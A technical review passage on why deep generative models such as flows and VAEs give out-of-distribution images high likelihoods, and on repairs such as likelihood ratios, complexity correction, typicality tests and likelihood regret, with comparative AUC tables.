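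Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, object that one distribution can have the same centre as another and less variance in every direction without overlapping it, like a ball in the hole of a ring. They found a plane that completely separates MNIST from FashionMNIST. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a classifier with one hidden layer of three units correctly classified more than 95% of the images in each dataset, using only 30 principal components.

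They also fitted a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to each training set and used its likelihood as the score. Its AUC was 1.0 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.865 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. A small masked autoregressive flow, which uses fully connected networks instead of convolutions, had AUCs of 1.0 and 0.918 on the same pairs. A larger version gave FashionMNIST images much higher likelihoods, but its AUC against MNIST fell to 0.735. The inversion therefore depends on the model as well as the variances of the two datasets, and a better fit to the training distribution can make detection worse.

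### Simple images are cheap to encode

Serrà and colleagues scored twelve datasets with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Likelihood seemed to fall as visual complexity rose. Constant images had the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters, MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothes. Random noise had the lowest, and traffic signs and TinyImageNet photographs had the next lowest.

They tested this on images that differed only in complexity. They averaged random noise over square blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide and enlarged the result to the original size, so the images ranged from pure noise to a single flat colour. The likelihood rose steadily with block size.

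They measured the complexity of ordinary images by file size after lossless compression, such as PNG, divided by the number of pixel values. This measure's correlation with the log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and below −0.75 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Compressed size would therefore detect OOD images about as well as the likelihood does, even though PNG isn't trained on CIFAR-10.

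*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a narrower version of this explanation for PixelCNN++. The likelihood of a FashionMNIST or MNIST image correlates strongly with its proportion of black pixels. Black background is easy to predict, and images of digits contain more of it than images of clothes.

Complexity predicts which OOD images will have high likelihoods, but it doesn't explain how a model can assign them such high densities and still almost never generate them. Three other explanations start from that puzzle.

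### High density with little probability

The probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, so a very small region can have a high density and almost no probability. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a high-dimensional Gaussian. If the variance is 1 in each of d dimensions, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie close to a sphere of radius √d around it. With 3,072 dimensions, the radius is about 55. The log-density at the mean is about 1,536 nats (0.72 bits per dimension) higher than at a typical sample, but in practice no sample falls near the mean.

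The typical set is the region that contains nearly all samples from a distribution. Formally, it consists of the inputs whose NLL is close to the distribution's average NLL, or entropy. On this explanation, SVHN images resemble the centre of the Gaussian because they have a high density under the CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set. A detector should then reject images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low.

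Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame errors in the model instead. Suppose the true distribution gives equal probability to a million images and zero probability to 10,000 OOD images, but a model spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the OOD images. Each in-distribution image then has probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, and each OOD image has 10⁻⁶. The model ranks every OOD image as more likely than every in-distribution one, but generates an OOD image only once in 100 samples on average. Its average NLL on in-distribution images rises by only 0.01, from about 13.82. With only 100 OOD images, misplacing 0.01% of the probability makes the two groups about equally likely and raises the NLL by 0.0001. An error of that size would not be noticeable in the model's samples or test likelihood.

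This kind of error is most dangerous when the OOD images occupy a small part of image space. That is more plausible for smooth images than for textured ones, because there are vastly more ways to fill a patch with texture than with one colour.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) makes the idea of a small region more precise with local intrinsic dimension. This is the number of directions in which one can move from an image and stay within the data. Images of a single flat colour have an intrinsic dimension of one if they are grey and three if they are coloured, even when each image has 3,072 pixel values.

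One example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The in-distribution part is a thin sheet with standard deviations 1, 1 and ε, and the OOD part is a thin thread with standard deviations ε, 1 and ε. If the thread has probability 0.001 and ε is 0.0001, the density at its centre is about ten times that at the centre of the sheet, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread. A model can therefore give low-dimensional data a high density while rarely generating it. It can't do the same for data of higher dimension than the training data without generating such data often, so the effect occurs only when the OOD data is simpler than the training data.

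Neither account alone explains why a model should put extra density on SVHN. Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that flows with convolutional layers rely on local patterns and correlations between neighbouring pixels, and house numbers follow those patterns too. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing the convolutions in Glow with fully connected layers improved OOD detection on difficult pairs but worsened the likelihoods. This fits the results of Just and Ghosal and links complexity to estimation error, because the model has learned rules that smooth images satisfy especially well.

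### Would a perfect model solve the problem?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even exact densities can't reliably identify anomalies, because an invertible re-encoding of the data can change which points have higher density. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, the point 0.9 has density 1.8 and the point 0.3 has density 0.6. If we record x⁴ instead, the change-of-variables formula gives the same two points densities of 0.62 and 5.56, which reverses their order. If we record x², every point has density 1, so likelihood can't distinguish between them.

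The same construction works in any number of dimensions, under mild conditions. Le Lan and Dinh show that the data can be re-encoded to make the density uniform, or to give each point almost any density. They argue that the set of outliers shouldn't change, because the re-encoded data contain the same information. A density-based detector therefore depends on an unstated assumption that the chosen encoding, usually raw pixel values, is the right one. The typicality test has the same weakness, because every point is typical of a uniform distribution.

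Zhang and colleagues reply that re-encoding can't make a zero density positive, an exception Yoon and colleagues also use. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the true density is positive everywhere. If the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 can never produce a house number, a perfect model gives all house numbers zero likelihood and detects them without error. This exception doesn't apply to existing flows, because a flow with a Gaussian latent density gives every image a positive density. Its rankings therefore still depend on the encoding.

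If the typical-set explanation is meant to describe the data and not only the model, it also requires SVHN to have positive density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution. It would then follow that no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly and that a wrong model could detect OOD images better than the true one, which Zhang and colleagues find implausible. They demonstrated the second consequence by treating a trained Glow as the true distribution and fitting another Glow to its samples. With faces as the OOD images, the true model had an AUC of 0.96 and the imperfect copy had 0.98.

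They also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Take a long sequence of independent coin flips with a 75% chance of heads. The most probable single sequence is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75% heads. Replacing one of those sequences with all heads would give a set of the same size with slightly higher total probability, so small size and high probability can't justify leaving out all heads.

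Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that the two datasets don't overlap, but doubt that poor model fit is the cause. They compared OOD images with images generated by the flow. The flow's density is exactly right for generated images by definition, but the OOD images often had higher likelihoods. This shows that an exact density doesn't guarantee lower likelihoods for OOD images when it is positive everywhere. The comparison doesn't rule out an error relative to the real photographs, and the example with a million images shows how small that error can be. Both papers describe models that assign OOD images a high density but a tiny probability. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test whether CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap, because only finite samples exist.

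Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score that gives many different images the same value, some OOD distribution yields an AUC of 0.5, even if the score uses the exact training distribution. The proof groups images with the same score and moves the probability within each group onto some of its members. This changes the distribution of the images but not the distribution of the scores. For example, one can take a two-dimensional Gaussian and reflect every point in the upper left and lower right quarters into the other two quarters. Each point keeps its distance from the centre and therefore its likelihood under the Gaussian. Researchers who claim that one score detects OOD images better than another therefore need to specify which OOD images they mean.

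### Four repairs

Each fix below starts from an ordinary likelihood model and changes the score. The next section covers likelihood regret, a related method for VAEs.

**The likelihood ratio** of Ren and colleagues uses a second model p₀, trained on images in which random noise has replaced some of the pixels:

s(x) = log p₀(x) − log p(x)

The noise damages the shapes of the clothes but leaves most of the background black. Both models should therefore predict the background about equally well, so its contribution cancels. With PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUC rose from 0.091 to 0.996. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) reports slightly lower AUCs from its own implementation, possibly because its PixelCNN++ was simpler. The method requires choosing a noise level, which Ren and colleagues did for CIFAR-10 by using greyscale CIFAR-10 images as a stand-in for OOD data.

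**The complexity correction** of Serrà and colleagues needs no second trained model. It subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's own bits per dimension:

s(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

This score is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor implicitly gives a high probability to every image it can store in few bits. A positive score means that the general-purpose compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the trained model does. With FLIF as the compressor and Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC against SVHN rose from 0.083 to 0.950. With PixelCNN++, it rose to 0.929, but the AUC against CIFAR-100 stayed close to chance at 0.535, and the AUC against TinyImageNet fell from 0.642 to 0.589.

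Serrà and colleagues took their in-distribution scores from the training images, which a model usually fits a little better than new ones. With Glow, unseen CIFAR-10 test images had an AUC of 0.618 against the training images, where 0.5 would be ideal. The AUC of 0.736 for CIFAR-100 therefore overstates how well the score separates the two datasets.

**The typicality test** of Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) scores a batch of M images together:

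s(x₁, …, x_M) = |average NLL of the batch − average NLL of the training data|

The threshold is set using many batches of held-out in-distribution images, so that about 1% of them raise a false alarm. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all SVHN batches of ten. These are detection rates for batches, so they are not comparable with AUCs for single images. With one image per batch, the score becomes the distance between that image's NLL and the training average.

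The test can't detect OOD data when its average NLL is the same as that of the in-distribution data. A Glow trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same likelihoods as faces. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave almost the same likelihoods to NotMNIST, a dataset of printed letters, and the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches of 25 images. With a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged 99% of NotMNIST batches of two images.

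**The dual threshold** of Kamkari and colleagues accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high enough:

accept x if log p(x) ≥ a and LID(x) ≥ b

For a flow, the intrinsic dimension LID(x) can be estimated from the derivatives of the inverse map, which turns latent vectors into images. The estimate is the number of independent latent directions in which a small step changes the image by more than a cut-off fitted to the training images. On one flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC against SVHN rose from 0.063 to 0.936.

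They also tested the likelihood ratio and the complexity correction with the same trained flows, so the scores are directly comparable. An arrow in the table points from the training data to the OOD data.

| Score | FashionMNIST → MNIST | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | MNIST → FashionMNIST | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | SVHN → CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
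| Likelihood ratio | 0.666 | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.944 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Complexity correction | 0.939 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.945 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Likelihood and intrinsic dimension | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

The likelihood ratio and the complexity correction improve detection when the training data are complex and worsen it when the data are simple. A flow trained on SVHN already gives faces low likelihoods, and subtracting the faces' large compressed size from their negative log-likelihood removes much of the gap between their scores and SVHN's. Tests that use only the dataset pairs on which likelihood fails don't show this drawback.

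The last row needs a more cautious reading because the AUCs of 0.987 and 0.996 in its last two columns follow partly from how the dual threshold is scored. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues count the highest detection rate among them. Finding that pair requires the OOD images. Setting b to zero gives back the plain likelihood, so by this measure the dual threshold can never do worse than likelihood alone. The scoring can't fully explain the improvement on SVHN, which is too large, and their plots show that likelihood and intrinsic dimension together clearly separate MNIST from FashionMNIST. A user without OOD examples would still have to choose both thresholds in advance and might do less well.

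### Reconstruction error from a flow

In exact arithmetic, a flow reconstructs every image perfectly. Computers round numbers, however, and Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, use the resulting errors as a score. If rounding changes the latent vector by δ_z and the reconstructed image by δ_x, then

‖x − f⁻¹(f(x))‖ ≤ Lip(f⁻¹) ‖δ_z‖ + ‖δ_x‖

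Lip(f⁻¹) is the largest factor by which the inverse stretches distances near the latent vector. If rounding moves the latent vector by one millionth and the inverse stretches distances by up to 10,000, the reconstruction can be wrong by up to one hundredth. Osada and colleagues expect this factor to be large just outside the region where the training data lie, because the density has to change abruptly there. They add that latent vectors very far from the typical sphere have tiny probabilities, which also increases rounding errors.

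Unlike an autoencoder, a flow has no bottleneck and discards no detail, so its reconstruction error depends on the numerical stability of the inverse. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee a large error for any particular OOD image. The error can also depend on implementation details, such as the numerical precision and the limits on the scales in the coupling layers, which Osada and colleagues restrict to between 0.5 and 1.

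They strengthen the score by moving the latent vector before inverting it. The flow should place in-distribution images near the sphere of radius √d. A vector z at another distance moves towards the sphere by

λ((‖z‖ − √d) / √d)²

where λ is a constant that they set to 50 for CIFAR-10. An image whose latent vector has length 56 moves by only 0.005, since √3,072 is 55.4. One with length 63.9 moves by 1.16. The inverse then returns a visibly different image, and the reconstruction error grows. The penalised error therefore combines rounding error with a typicality score.

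Osada and colleagues compared these errors with likelihood-based scores built on the same Glow design. They didn't report the plain likelihood, so the closest comparisons are the likelihood ratio and the complexity correction. The table also includes latent typicality, which directly uses the distance from the typical sphere as a score.

| Score | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | CIFAR-10 → TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 → bedrooms | TinyImageNet → CelebA | TinyImageNet → bedrooms |
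|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.598 | 0.381 | 0.333 | 0.928 | 0.700 |
| Complexity correction | 0.720 | 0.820 | 0.789 | 0.398 | 0.480 |
| Latent typicality | 0.849 | 0.842 | 0.904 | 0.975 | 0.988 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.959 | 0.467 | 0.620 |
| Penalised reconstruction error | 0.936 | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.956 | 0.990 |

With CIFAR-10 as the training data, plain reconstruction error beats all three scores above it. With TinyImageNet, reconstruction error falls to about chance on faces, and the penalty accounts for nearly all the success. Latent typicality alone does slightly better on faces in the TinyImageNet case and almost as well on bedrooms.

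The reconstruction error has a clearer advantage on adversarial images, which are ordinary photographs changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. On one set made from CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.961, compared with 0.511 for latent typicality. Osada and colleagues traced the difference to the latent vector, where one part was longer than normal and another was shorter, so the whole vector had a normal length.

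They chose λ after comparing results on CelebA and on one set of adversarial images, both of which also appear in the final tests. This gives the penalised error some advantage over a method tuned without OOD data, although the plain error has no λ to tune. Their OOD data also leave out SVHN, MNIST and constant images, where likelihood most strongly favours the OOD images. The results show that rounding errors can carry useful information about photographs, but not whether a flow's reconstruction error avoids the bias towards simple images.

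## Two scores from one variational autoencoder

Osada and colleagues could compute a reconstruction error for a flow only because computers round numbers. A VAE provides both a reconstruction error and a likelihood score by design, since its bound on the likelihood is a reconstruction term plus one other term. If the two scores rank images differently, the cause is the other term, the weight the bound gives each term, or how the bound measures reconstruction.

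### The bound and its two terms

Let p(z) be the prior over codes, p(x | z) the decoder's distribution over images for a given code, and q(z | x) the encoder's distribution over codes for a given image. The likelihood of an image is an average over all codes:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

Almost no code drawn from the prior decodes to anything like x, so estimating this average by random sampling would take an enormous number of codes. The encoder proposes codes that fit x. Multiplying and dividing by q(z | x) turns the integral into an average over the encoder's codes, written E_q:

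log p(x) = log E_q[p(x | z) p(z) / q(z | x)]

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the right-hand side is at least E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)). This is the ELBO. Reversing its sign gives a score:

−ELBO(x) = E_q[−log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first part is the reconstruction term. The second is the KL term, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log q(z | x) − log p(z) over the encoder's codes. It is zero when the encoder returns the prior itself. If the prior is a standard Gaussian, and the encoder gives the i-th number of the code a mean mᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ, then

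KL = ½ Σ (mᵢ² + sᵢ² − log sᵢ² − 1)

A number in the code with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the KL term. A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 1.81 nats, and one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 3.81 nats. The KL term therefore grows when a code is precise as well as when it is unusual.

The bound falls short of log p(x) by KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)), where p(z | x) is the distribution over codes that the prior and decoder together imply for x. This shortfall varies from image to image, so the bound can rank images differently from the exact NLL. The shortfall may well be larger for OOD images, because the encoder was not trained on them.

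Papers on VAEs use "likelihood" for the ELBO or for a tighter estimate, the importance-weighted bound. This bound is the logarithm of the average of p(x | z) p(z) / q(z | x) over K codes z drawn from the encoder. If two codes give log-ratios of −100 and −96, the ELBO estimate is their mean, −98, while the importance-weighted estimate is −96.7. The ELBO takes one pass through the encoder and usually one through the decoder, while the importance-weighted bound takes K passes through the decoder. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) reports a time of about 0.3 seconds per image for the importance-weighted bound.

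### The pixel variance sets the weights

If the decoder adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every pixel, the reconstruction term is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus the same constant for every image. Suppose image A has a squared error of 10 and a KL term of 40, and image B has 14 and 20.

| Pixel variance σ² | Negative ELBO of A | Negative ELBO of B | More outlying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 27 | A |
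| 0.1 | 90 | 90 | Tie |
| 0.05 | 140 | 160 | B |

Ranking by reconstruction error alone always selects B. Ranking by the bound selects B only when the variance is below 0.1. At 0.1, the difference of 4 in squared error contributes as much to the bound as the difference of 20 in KL. The table uses one trained model and changes only the variance in the score. Retraining with another variance would also change the errors and the KL terms.

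Many implementations set the variance implicitly. The VAE in *Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection* (2026) minimises the summed squared error plus the KL term, which is equivalent to setting σ² = ½, and then uses only the reconstruction error to detect anomalies. Averaging the squared error over the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour image, instead of summing it, would be equivalent to a variance of 1,536, and the KL term would make up nearly all of the score. *Self-supervised quality evaluation of grid maps without ground truth* (2026) divides the squared error by 2c, so c corresponds to σ². A β-VAE multiplies the KL term by β, which for Gaussian pixels is the same as multiplying the variance by β, apart from the overall scale.

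One principled option is to fit σ² to the training data. The best-fitting value is the mean squared error per pixel value. The reconstruction term then averages half a nat per pixel value, or 1,536 nats for a CIFAR-10 image. A code of 100 numbers at 3.81 nats each would add only 381 nats.

The weight on the KL term in training also affects how well reconstruction error works as a score. Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection*, trained β-VAEs on brain scans of healthy people and used the normalised residuals to locate simulated signs of Alzheimer's disease. Raising β, the KL weight, from 1 to 50 increased the squared reconstruction error on healthy scans by about 11%. But average precision, which measures how well the residuals pick out the affected parts of the brain, rose from 48% to 56% on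 the milder simulated cases. A heavier KL term keeps the codes closer together and makes the decoder smoother, so the decoder reproduces fewer abnormalities. The benefit did not extend to whole scans of 50 real patients and 50 healthy controls, where all the models had AUCs between 0.806 and 0.810.

### When the KL term adds information

In the earlier PCA example, the reconstruction error didn't measure how far a point lay along the subspace. The KL term measures something similar to that distance, because it includes the squared length of the mean code. It can therefore detect an image that the decoder reproduces well from an unusual code. It can't help if the OOD images have the same kinds of code as the training images, and it misleads if their codes lie closer to the prior. The latter is a risk for simple images, which may need less precise codes as well as leaving smaller residuals.

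Huang, He and Lui (2024), in *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood*, sort OOD images into four cases, according to whether their codes and their reconstruction errors overlap with those of in-distribution images. The reconstruction and KL terms both fail only when both overlap. In the other cases, adding the terms can still hide an outlier, because a low reconstruction term can cancel a high KL term. The norm of the mean code, used as a score by itself, gave AUCs between 0.22 and 0.76, with no steady trend as the code grew from 1 to 5,000 numbers.

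The KL term can also lose its influence without cancellation if the reconstruction term varies much more between images. Suppose the KL term has a standard deviation of 10 nats and is 30 nats higher on average for OOD images, while the reconstruction term has a standard deviation of 100 nats and the same average for both groups. If the terms follow independent normal distributions, the KL term alone has an AUC of 0.983, but the sum has an AUC of only 0.584. A pixel variance ten times as large would reduce the reconstruction term's standard deviation to 10 nats and raise the AUC of the sum to 0.933.

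Huang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models*, found this kind of dominance in a different model whose likelihood also splits in two. A neural rendering model runs a convolutional classifier in reverse, from a class label through increasingly detailed images to pixels. Its latent variables record which features to draw in each layer and where. The log-likelihood is approximately

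log p(x) ≈ −‖x − x̂‖² / (2σ²) + log π(z)

where x̂ is the rendered image and π(z) the probability of the chosen latent variables. The approximation holds as σ² approaches zero, where the weight on the reconstruction error grows without limit, so the formula itself favours that term.

With the model trained on CIFAR-10, the reconstruction term determined most of the likelihood. The images with the highest likelihoods had dull backgrounds and little contrast, and the likelihoods of SVHN images overlapped heavily with those of CIFAR-10. Log π(z) separated the datasets better, averaging −5.66 on CIFAR-10 test images, −8.16 on SVHN and −17.60 on CelebA faces, whose contrast Huang, Dai and colleagues had reduced to make the test harder. The full log-likelihoods for the same three sets averaged −55.63, −59.64 and −58.69. If these figures are on one scale, faces were about 12 lower than CIFAR-10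 on log π(z) but only 3 lower in total, because their easier reconstruction offset most of the gap.

The latent term still overlapped a good deal for CIFAR-100, and its success depended on a special training penalty. Huang, Dai and colleagues report averages and histograms but no AUCs. Their latent term is the probability of one chosen set of variables, not a KL divergence. The study shows how a useful latent signal can disappear in a likelihood, but not how often this happens in VAEs.

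Two papers from 2026 give AUCs for separate terms of a single trained VAE. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) applies a VAE with a Gaussian-mixture prior to sensor readings from industrial test plants. It focuses on hard faults, in which no single sensor leaves its normal range. The latent term is the NLL of the code under the nearest Gaussian in the mixture.

In *Multi-Mode Quantum Annealing for Generative Representation Learning with Boltzmann Priors*, Kim and Park (2026) trained a VAE on one MNIST digit at a time and treated the other nine as OOD. Their prior is a Boltzmann machine, an energy-based model over 1,000 binary latent variables, so the KL term is the average energy of the code, minus the entropy of the encoder's distribution, plus a constant.

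| Test | Reconstruction term | Latent term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water distribution, hard faults (Apartsin and Aperstein) | 0.490 | 0.663 | 0.494 |
| Industrial control, hard faults (Apartsin and Aperstein) | 0.689 | 0.760 | 0.689 |
| One MNIST digit against the rest (Kim and Park) | 0.862 | 0.720 (energy only) | Not reported |

In both industrial tests the latent term was the better score, but the sum performed almost the same as the reconstruction term. The water figures are rough because they come from only 19 faulty time windows. Selecting hard faults also favours the latent term, because a fault that keeps every sensor in range is easier to reconstruct. An unfamiliar digit has strokes where a decoder trained on one digit rarely produces them, so the reconstruction term does better on MNIST, where the entropy alone had an AUC of 0.599.

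Kim and Park also tested their model on stock-market data, where both scores were lower in crises than in normal times. Share prices move together in a crisis, which makes the pattern of correlations simpler and easier to reconstruct. The reported AUCs of 0.793 for reconstruction and 0.757 for energy therefore depend on reversing the sign of both scores. Kim and Park argue that the KL term of an ordinary Gaussian-prior VAE is mostly noise with 1,000 latent variables, but its AUC of 0.744 was only slightly below the energy's.

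Huang, He and Lui keep three numbers for each image instead of adding the terms: the reconstruction error, the length of the mean code and the length of the vector of standard deviations. They fit a second, simpler detector to these numbers on the training images, and it flags unusually low values as well as unusually high ones. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUC was 0.99, compared with 0.08 for the ELBO. The reconstruction error alone, passed through the same second detector, reached 0.96. So most of the improvement came from flagging low values as well as high ones, and separating the terms added about 0.03. These are the best test AUCs from many VAEs with different code lengths and training objectives, and a user without OOD data couldn't have picked the best model.

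### The choice of pixel distribution

The reconstruction term depends on the distribution that the decoder assigns to each pixel. Gaussian noise leads to squared error. Another option is a categorical distribution over the 256 pixel values, as in PixelCNN. A third option treats each pixel as a coin flip, or Bernoulli variable, and *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) describes it as a common choice for pixels scaled to between 0 and 1. The Bernoulli term for a pixel value x and a reconstruction x̂ is the binary cross-entropy:

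−x log x̂ − (1 − x) log(1 − x̂)

A coin flip has only two outcomes, so this is a proper likelihood only when every pixel is exactly black (0) or white (1). The cross-entropy of a perfect reconstruction is zero for a black or white pixel but positive for any grey one (0.69 for mid-grey). A black pixel wrongly reconstructed as mid-grey therefore gets the same score as a mid-grey pixel reconstructed perfectly.

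The Bernoulli term and the squared error can rank images in opposite orders. For example, a 784-pixel black-and-white drawing reconstructed with an error of 0.1 at every pixel has a Bernoulli term of about 83 nats and a squared error of 7.84. A uniformly mid-grey image of the same size, reconstructed perfectly, has a Bernoulli term of about 543 nats and a squared error of 0. The orders differ because the Bernoulli term is the sum of a measure of mismatch, which is zero for a perfect reconstruction, and an entropy that depends only on the image.

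Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2020), in *Bayesian Autoencoders*, attribute the inversion on FashionMNIST against MNIST to this entropy, because the digits' black backgrounds allow higher Bernoulli likelihoods. In an ensemble of five autoencoders, the correlation between an image's log-likelihood and its proportion of zeros was 0.81. The problem remained with the continuous Bernoulli distribution, which adds the missing normalising constant but gave a correlation of 0.87.

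Yong and colleagues propose two fixes. The first is to use Gaussian pixels with a variance of 1. The second keeps the Bernoulli distribution but scores an image by the variance of its log-likelihood instead of the average. For a VAE, they draw 100 codes for the image, compute its log-likelihood under each, and take the variance of the results. They also tested models with random weights instead of random codes, taking the variance over draws of the weights or over the members of an ensemble. The table gives the AUCs on FashionMNIST against MNIST.

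| Model | Bernoulli, average | Gaussian, average | Bernoulli, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.230 | 0.978 | – |
| VAE | 0.393 | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| Autoencoder with random dropout | 0.224 | 0.977 | 0.983 |
| Ensemble of five autoencoders | 0.230 | 0.976 | 0.999 |

Both fixes work on this pair, and the Gaussian one requires nothing extra. But neither works when CIFAR-10 is the training data and SVHN is the OOD data. The VAE's AUC was 0.045 with Gaussian pixels and 0.051 with the Bernoulli variance. The unmodified Bernoulli score did best, with an AUC of 0.604. Yong and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to copy any image. That would explain poor detection, but an AUC of 0.045 also requires systematically smaller errors on SVHN's house numbers, which fits the lack of detail in those images. The unmodified Bernoulli score may avoid this reversed ranking because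 its entropy part is larger for mid-tones, which are common in house numbers.

The "likelihood" in these experiments is the reconstruction term without the KL term. When pixels are modelled as Gaussian with variance 1, this term ranks images exactly as squared error does. The results therefore compare two ways of measuring reconstruction, and they don't show that likelihood itself detects out-of-distribution images better with Gaussian pixels.

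The Bernoulli distribution can't be the only cause either. Xiao and colleagues used categorical pixels, and their VAE still had an AUC of 0.201 on FashionMNIST against MNIST. A categorical decoder can also be almost certain about a black background, so black pixels add little to its loss. Huang, He and Lui used the same VAE architecture and reported an AUC of 0.87 for the ELBO on the same pair. They tried both Gaussian and categorical decoders with various code lengths and published the best results, so any of these choices could account for the difference.

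### Likelihood regret

The ELBO's shortfall varies between images, and Xiao and colleagues turn this weakness into a score. Their likelihood regret measures how much the bound improves when the code distribution is tailored to the test image:

1. Compute the bound for the image with the trained encoder and decoder.
2. Freeze the decoder and adjust the encoder to raise the bound on this one image.
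3. Compute the bound again and subtract the first value from the second.

A trained encoder should already be close to optimal for an in-distribution image, leaving little room for improvement, but it may be far from optimal for an OOD image. Step 2 takes 100 gradient steps when it adjusts all the encoder's weights, and 300 in a variant that adjusts only the mean and standard deviation of the code. The optimization restarts from the trained encoder for each test image.

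The bound is exactly log p(x) minus the shortfall. Refitting doesn't change the decoder, so log p(x) cancels in the subtraction, and likelihood regret equals the reduction in the shortfall. The NLL misses simple images because the decoder gives them a high likelihood. A high likelihood alone can't produce a low likelihood regret, but the cancellation also discards any useful information in the likelihood.

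In practice, Xiao and colleagues compute both bounds with importance weighting. This makes the regret harder to interpret, because with enough codes both bounds approach log p(x) and the regret approaches zero. The score therefore needs a bound loose enough to be improved.

Refitting took less than 0.3 seconds per image on average, about as long as one importance-weighted estimate. This speed may be acceptable for occasional checks but is far slower than one pass through an autoencoder. The table compares the scores on the same trained VAEs, with regret computed by refitting the whole encoder.

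| Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.988 |
| FashionMNIST | Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 0.731 | 0.994 |
| FashionMNIST | Constant images | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.008 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 0.494 | 0.691 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant images | 0.258 | 0.974 |
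| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 1.000 | 0.994 |

The gains are largest where the likelihood is most strongly inverted. Faces and scenes remain difficult, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to textures that resemble those of CIFAR-10, since an encoder that handles such textures well leaves little to improve. Adjusting only the code's mean and standard deviation did slightly worse on most pairs, with an AUC of 0.843 on SVHN.

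When the two datasets are swapped, regret does worse than the plain likelihood. In the appendix to *Likelihood Regret*, a VAE trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 0.982 using the likelihood and 0.924 using regret. On constant images, though, the likelihood had an AUC of 0.213 and regret had 1.

The method depends on the narrow code. When Xiao and colleagues refitted the decoder instead of the encoder, the AUC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell to 0.212, and refitting both gave 0.195. A decoder can be refitted to almost any single image, so the improvement no longer depends on whether the image resembles the training data.

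Changing β, the weight of the KL term in training, made little difference to either score. With β between 0.1 and 10, the AUC on SVHN stayed between 0.153 and 0.194 for likelihood and between 0.835 and 0.873 for regret. The KL term probably has little influence on the likelihood ranking, since a hundredfold change in its training weight had such a small effect.

Two repairs from the previous section worked less well on these VAEs than on flows and autoregressive models. The likelihood ratio had an AUC of 0.265 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The complexity correction, with PNG as the compressor, had an AUC of 0.912 on that pair, higher than regret's, but only 0.032 on noise. Noise takes only 1.86 more bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 images under a VAE, compared with 5.33 more under Glow, so subtracting the large compressed size of noise more than cancels the difference.

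Xiao and colleagues didn't report the AUC of reconstruction error alone. The closest result is for Denouden and colleagues' score, which adds Mahalanobis distance to reconstruction error. Its AUC was 0.877 on FashionMNIST against MNIST but only 0.279 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the VAE also reconstructed the SVHN house numbers well.

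## Energy versus reconstruction error in energy-based models

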